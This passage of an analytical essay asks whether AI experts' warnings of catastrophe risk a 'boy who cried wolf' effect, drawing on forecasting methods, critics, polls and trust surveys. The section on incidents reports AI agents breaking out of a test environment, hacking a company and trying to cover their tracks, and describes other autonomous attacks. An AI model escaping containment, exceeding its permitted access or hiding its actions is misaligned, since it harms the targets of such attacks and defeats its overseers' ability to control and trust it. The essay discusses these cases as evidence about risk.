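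The dispute over how much quiet years should count matters much less for a danger that has existed for only ten years. If they count in full, the chance that a claim of 5% a year is right falls from 50% to 38%, rather than staying at 50%, so a clean record is weak evidence of safety either way.

People can also look for evidence that does not depend on their own survival. Tegmark and Bostrom noted that no planet from Mercury to Neptune has collapsed into a black hole in 4.6 billion years. They also argued that if disasters regularly destroyed whole regions of space, most observers would live on planets that formed much earlier than Earth. They concluded from this, with 95% confidence, that such disasters happen less than once every 2.5 billion years on average. Thomas, who treats survival as ordinary evidence, gets 4.5 billion years. Tegmark and Bostrom warn that their limit does not generally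 apply to man-made disasters, such as nuclear war, that became possible only with new technology.

### What people can score instead

Scientists can estimate how likely a disaster is by studying smaller versions of it. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that threatened civilisation, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can use them to estimate how often larger ones occur. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how big an asteroid would have to be to darken the sky and ruin farming worldwide. Narayanan and Kapoor, who describe this method, think it works only because asteroids are a purely physical system. Large and small asteroids follow the same laws, whereas a minor accident with a new technology may have different causes from a catastrophe.

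Short-term predictions are another substitute. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity with 169 participants. Some were experts in a relevant field, and others were "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of forecasting other events. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The two groups were about equally accurate overall (*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*). Yet the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave only 0.38%. The groups' similar accuracy on short-term questions gives no reason to prefer either figure.

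Short-term questions are more useful if the two sides choose ones whose answers they disagree about. Suppose a warner gives an event an 80% chance of happening within a year and a sceptic gives it 20%. If it does not happen, the odds shift towards the sceptic by a factor of four. For a claim that an event has a 5% chance of happening each year, it would take about 28 years without the event to weaken the claim as much. But a successful prediction supports only the part of the argument it came from. If two people agree that a fire will spread but disagree about whether the sprinklers will put it out, watching the fire spread will not settle their disagreement.

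Someone who warns of a disaster can also explain how it would happen, so that others can test the steps. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) ask this of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book argues that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. They write that a theory with no testable predictions about earlier systems is "functionally unfalsifiable". Iben Browning's earthquake forecast had faults, but it was easier to test. Browning expected tides to trigger the earthquake, so seismologists could check whether strong tides had set off earthquakes in the past without waiting for December 1990.

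Conditional forecasts help when people might avert the event. A health agency could forecast a 10% chance of a severe outbreak if nobody is vaccinated and a 2% chance if most people are. After a successful vaccination campaign, a quiet winter would test only the 2% forecast. Giving both figures also prevents a mistake that another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay described. If astronomers found an asteroid heading for the Earth and everyone expected engineers to deflect it, a single forecast would put the risk of impact near zero, and somebody might conclude that there was no need to deflect it.

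A dishonest warner could exploit conditional forecasts by attaching every alarming number to a condition that will never be met. A set of conditional forecasts is worth scoring only if it includes some forecasts that are likely to have their conditions met and could then turn out to be wrong.

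## What the evidence implies for experts who warn about AI

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned as a researcher at Anthropic, a leading AI company, and warned that advanced AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), then put the chance at 10% or more over the next ten years. Within days the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, called for slower development. Critics compared them to the boy who cried wolf.

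### Accusations of hype and borrowed distrust

*Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026) accuses the industry of "criti-hype", meaning exaggerated self-criticism that makes a product look powerful, and treats warnings of extinction as free advertising. Jones says that journalists repeat round numbers such as 10% or 20% without asking for evidence, and that earlier alarms about lost jobs and loss of control have not come true. The essay appeared on the website of Pull the Plug, a group that campaigns against AI's harms, and it accepts that rogue AI might build biological weapons or attack vital infrastructure. Jones argues that exaggeration makes these dangers harder to take seriously and leads people to suspect that companies want regulation only to hold back their rivals.

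Hendershott (2026) argues in *The Boy Who Cried AI* that after years of other people's alarms about the climate, the pandemic and new technologies, even a sincere warning about AI sounds false. Hendershott lives in an old house by the sea that was supposed to have flooded long ago. One dry house is weak evidence about rising seas, but the argument holds even if the earlier warnings were right, as long as people believe they were wrong. People may then distrust AI experts because of mistakes that the experts did not make, and a perfect record of their own would not help the experts much.

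Some evidence points against this kind of spillover. Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025), in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, asked Americans to rate different groups of scientists on qualities such as credibility and prudence, using a five-point scale. Liberals rated climate scientists 1.32 points higher than conservatives did in 2023, but the gap for AI scientists in 2025 was 0.28 points. If distrust of climate warnings had carried over to AI, the two gaps should be more alike. However, the survey predates the warnings of 2026, and its respondents may have been thinking of scientists who build AI, not those who warn about it.

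### How defenders reply

The accusation about profit is the easiest to check. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, points out that the company leaders gave the same warnings before they had AI companies. Researchers with no product to sell are worried too. Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented work at major AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe and permanent. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) notes that the warnings may also hurt the companies if they lead voters to demand regulation.

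This is good evidence that most of the warnings are sincere, so Aesop's boy is a poor comparison. But sincere people can be wrong, and can also profit from what they believe. 凤凰网's *AI公司频频警告人类末日，真担忧还是另一种炫技？* (2026) is a Chinese account of a discussion among editors at the technology site TechCrunch. One of them, Kirsten Korosec, said that executives may be truly worried while their warnings also advertise how capable their software is. A resignation is harder to explain by self-interest, and another editor, Anthony Ha, distinguished Coxon from the executives because Coxon had given up a job.

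The critics' case is weaker on failed predictions. People who accuse AI experts of crying wolf rarely name a catastrophe that an expert predicted for a date now past. When one defender publicly asked for examples, none of the replies qualified. However, the request reached fewer than 10,000 people, and they leaned towards one side. Some replies cited campaigners who had proposed strict rules for AI models no more powerful than ones already in use. These proposals were precautions rather than predictions of disaster, but people who hear that a model needs strict rules, and then use models like it for years without harm, have some reason to think that the campaigners overestimated the danger.

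Other defenders accept that there will be false alarms but argue that they are worth it. If losing the flock is 100 times as bad as running up the hill for nothing, the villagers can accept up to 99 false alarms for every wolf. This is the cost-loss model with a ratio of 1%. The arithmetic is right, but it assumes everyone has the same stakes. Suppose one alarm in 20 is real. The shepherd, whose cost-loss ratio is 1%, wants the neighbours to come every time. A neighbour who owns only a few sheep, and whose ratio is 10%, is better off staying at home. People's stakes in AI may differ even more, because slower development could mean lost profits for one person and a later cure for another.

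### Speaking now or saving credibility

Some people who worry about AI saw the risk of a cry-wolf effect early. In 2023, when prominent scientists and executives were endorsing warnings of extinction, one of their allies feared that the message had caught on too soon. If AI that could threaten humanity was still more than ten years away, the alarm might look silly by 2028, just as the danger was becoming acute. Others replied that AI would keep doing impressive things, so few people would think the warnings had been baseless, and that reply has held up well so far.

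An expert who is unsure of the timing might still consider keeping quiet now in order to be believed later. Let p be the chance that the danger comes soon, and assume that otherwise it comes later. Let d be the share of the later audience that a false alarm now would drive away. Speaking now reaches people in time with probability p, and costs the later warning a share d of its audience with probability 1 − p. Speaking is the better choice if

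p > (1 − p) × d, or equivalently p > d ÷ (1 + d).

In the British game of ten seasons, a history of false alarms reduced what people would pay for protection by about 8%. If a false alarm about AI weakens the response to a later warning by the same 8%, an expert should warn early whenever the chance of early danger is above about 7%. If it weakens the response by 25%, the threshold rises to 20%, and an expert who puts the chance of early danger at 10% should wait.

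Most of the evidence from real emergencies suggests that d is small. The calculation also favours waiting more than it should, because it assumes the danger is certain to come eventually and leaves out the extra time an early warning gives people to prepare.

### Incidents and a warning before the event

Sceptics can no longer say that AI systems have never escaped anyone's control. In August 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a closed test environment and reached the internet. About 700 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, then hacked the AI company Hugging Face and tried to cover their tracks. ABC11's *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026) took these details from reports by two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, so OpenAI is not their only source. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed autonomous cyberattacks involving their own AI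 systems. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June.

Two months after OpenAI disclosed the attack, Jones wrote that none of the industry's fears had come to pass, but loss of control already had, at least on a small scale. The attacks support one step in the experts' argument, that AI agents sometimes pursue a task in harmful ways that nobody intended and try to hide it. They do not show that AI is likely to kill everyone, and in the attacks that ABC11 describes, the companies had deliberately removed safeguards to see what the models could do. Experts still disagree about the later steps in the argument. Sauvik Das, who studies AI and cybersecurity at Carnegie Mellon University, told ABC News that nobody had yet made a compelling argument for how AI could destroy humanity, and that shortages of computing power and good data stood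 in the way.

Anthropic has also warned about an event in advance. Jones had said there was no evidence of recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for this kind of acceleration that applies whether the company has observed the acceleration or only expects it. In an amended securities filing on 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models, not what it had observed in current ones.

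This follows the logic of the cost-loss model, since a company that waits until it is certain may have too little time to respond. However, outsiders can't easily check an expectation. Five days earlier, METR had used Anthropic's internal data to report that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought this was probably in large part because AI was helping with the research, so the acceleration may already have begun. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster, so the public has to trust METR's judgement.

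### How far the evidence from other dangers applies

Warnings about AI differ from weather warnings in most of the ways that affect how people respond.

| | Tornado and hurricane warnings | Warnings of catastrophe from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Thousands of US tornado warnings a year | Many statements, few of them about a specific event |
| Time horizon | Minutes to days | Years to decades |
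| Feedback | Usually within hours or days | Months for small incidents, never for extinction |
| Cost of action | A few minutes in a basement, or several days away from home | Slower development and delayed benefits |
| Number of speakers | One official service, which broadcasters repeat | Many researchers, companies and campaigners, who disagree |
| Financial interest | Forecasters gain little from a warning | Some speakers own or work for AI companies |
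| Audience | Residents, who can protect themselves | Governments, companies and voters, who mostly act through rules |

Many experts warn about AI, which creates a problem that a single weather service does not have. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found two camps, one that sees AI as a tool people can control and another that sees it as an agent they may not be able to control. Although 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, no one speaks for all of them. Suppose that 100 experts comment regularly and each independently exaggerates in one month out of 50. The public will hear at least one exaggerated claim in about 87% of months (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87). If people treat the experts as a single source, that source will seem to exaggerate in most months.

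These differences make some findings from earlier research safer to apply to AI than others.

| Finding elsewhere | Does it apply to AI warnings? | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of blame discourages experts from warning of unlikely disasters | Yes, since Caviola and colleagues surveyed AI researchers too | Fairly high |
| People's beliefs about false alarms often differ from the record | Yes, and more so, because AI warnings have no official record | Fairly high |
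| Suspected self-interest weakens trust | Yes, although most of the evidence is correlational | Moderate |
| An escape without visible damage makes people less careful | Probably, after incidents that seem harmless | Moderate |
| The ability to check an alarm weakens the cry-wolf effect | Yes for specialists with access, but hardly for the public | Moderate |
| Frequent warnings tire people even when they are true | Probably, although most of the evidence concerns sirens and phone alerts | Low to moderate |
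| Stating a probability improves decisions | Perhaps, but people in the experiments usually had many rounds to learn from | Low to moderate |
| False alarms reduce compliance only slightly, if at all | Unclear | Low |

AI experts would most like to rely on the last finding. But the same loss of trust could have a much larger effect in their case, because a government that half trusts AI experts may not slow down a valuable industry, whereas a resident who half trusts forecasters may still take shelter. On the other hand, governments can question experts and commission their own tests, which residents cannot do when a siren sounds. That should help, although it did not keep Israel's leaders from being surprised by the attack in 1973.

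Giving probabilities may also protect the credibility of AI experts less than it protects that of weather forecasters. Jones sees Hubinger's 10% as a reason for suspicion, and Ha described it as a subjective figure with no calculation that anyone could verify. A weather service, by contrast, can point to hundreds of earlier forecasts made in the same way.

### Surveys of trust and concern

If failed warnings were seriously damaging trust, public concern about AI should fall as the years pass without a catastrophe. YouGov, a polling company, asked 20,810 Americans in April 2023 how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth". Later polls repeated the question, including polls in YouGov (2023) and YouGov (2025) and one reported by MarketingProfs.

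| Date | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |

The ten-point fall in concern by late 2024 is too large to be chance. A cry-wolf effect could explain it, but concern would also have fallen if news coverage had shifted to other topics. Most of the lost concern returned by June 2025 without any catastrophe, so if the warnings of 2023 did any damage, it did not last. A reader commenting on *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it* points out that the question's phrase "how concerned" is ambiguous, and some people may be saying how bad extinction would be, not how likely they think it is.

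Polls in 2026 found widespread concern, but they do not extend this trend because they used different questions. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) describes a Politico poll in which about two-thirds saw at least a moderate chance that AI could destroy humanity, and only 26% thought that AI leaders' warnings were a marketing stunt. Both polls took place in September, soon after the resignation and the disclosures of attacks, and neither can separate the effect of the warnings from that of the events.

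The public believes these warnings without trusting the people who give them. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, so at least 47% of Americans must have been both worried about human survival and distrustful of those leaders. In Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026), Elon Musk's warnings impressed many respondents, but most did not trust him to manage the risk. In Aesop's fable, the villagers don't believe in the wolf because they distrust the boy. With AI, distrust can instead strengthen belief in the danger, because someone who thinks a company is reckless has more reason to fear what it builds.

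Trust in AI scientists was low before the warnings of 2026 and was not falling. Walter and colleagues found that Americans rated the trustworthiness of AI scientists at 2.99 out of 5 in 2024 and 2.97 in 2025, compared with 3.60 and 3.56 for scientists in general. AI scientists scored worst on causing unintended consequences. This distrust looks more like a fear of carelessness than a reaction to false alarms.

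People who believe warnings about AI do not always treat it as a priority. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026. In the poll, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. About nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely did not name AI. They may have felt they could do nothing about it, or they may have had more immediate problems. The old American terrorism alerts produced a similar gap between belief and action.

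No experiment seems to have tested how people respond to an AI warning after earlier ones have failed. The closest study is *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which surveyed 89 people before and after a talk and discussion at Harvard about a book that predicts human extinction from AI. Their median estimate of the risk rose from 50% to 70%. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it, whereas none of the self-described experts raised theirs and 20% lowered it. The participants had chosen to attend, and there was no comparison group. The results suggest that a warning can still persuade newcomers, but they don't show whether it would persuade people who had already heard several.

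None of these surveys included policymakers, whose response may matter most. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) cites a poll of how voters judge their leaders, not of what the leaders themselves think. President Donald Trump dismissed the warnings in September 2026 but announced a task force on AI in early October, so an initial dismissal need not be final. One politician's behaviour cannot show whether earlier AI warnings made leaders more sceptical.

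### Advice for AI experts

Experiments on other dangers suggest that experts should give a probability together with the action they recommend, although nobody has tested this on repeated warnings about AI. Students in Bolton and Katok's game followed advice to protect themselves more often when they also saw the probability. An expert could say, "I think there is a 10% chance of this by 2036, which is enough to justify outside testing now."

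Experts should also say plainly when they think a disaster is unlikely but worth preventing. Caviola and colleagues found that this reduces blame after a false alarm. It is harder to do in a headline than in a report, but experts can put both points in the same sentence to make it harder for journalists to separate them.

After an incident, experts should explain what could realistically have gone wrong, because the near-miss experiments suggest that people otherwise take too much comfort from a lucky escape. After the attack on Hugging Face, for example, Krystal Jackson of the Institute for Security and Technology told ABC News that vague instructions might next time lead a swarm of agents to attack hospitals. Such a warning is fair only if the expert can explain how the same failure would lead to the worse outcome.

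The remaining advice is inferred from the evidence and has not been tested directly. The most useful step may be to distinguish between present AI models and future ones. When experts expect a new model to be safe but fear its successors, they should say so on the day of its release. Otherwise, each harmless release will look like another false alarm. Experts who propose rules for present models as a precaution should also say that they do not expect those models to cause a disaster. They can forecast what will happen with and without the rules, so that an event that the rules prevent does not count against them.

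Companies that warn about AI should let people with no stake in the company examine the evidence. The companies would still have a financial interest, but the public would have a reason to believe the warning other than an executive's word. Where publishing the evidence would be dangerous, independent evaluators could see all of it and state what the company withheld, as METR did. Companies could also support rules that bind them as well as their competitors, which would make it harder to accuse them of using regulation against rivals. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% of Americans favoured requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development.

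Experts can reach more people if they do not treat present harms as a distraction. Quinnipiac found that 52% of Americans worried more about people using AI to do harm, while 33% worried more about AI agents acting on their own. Measures such as outside testing and incident reporting can help with both. They would still be useful if catastrophic AI took decades to arrive, so an expert who recommended them would have less to regret after a long quiet period.
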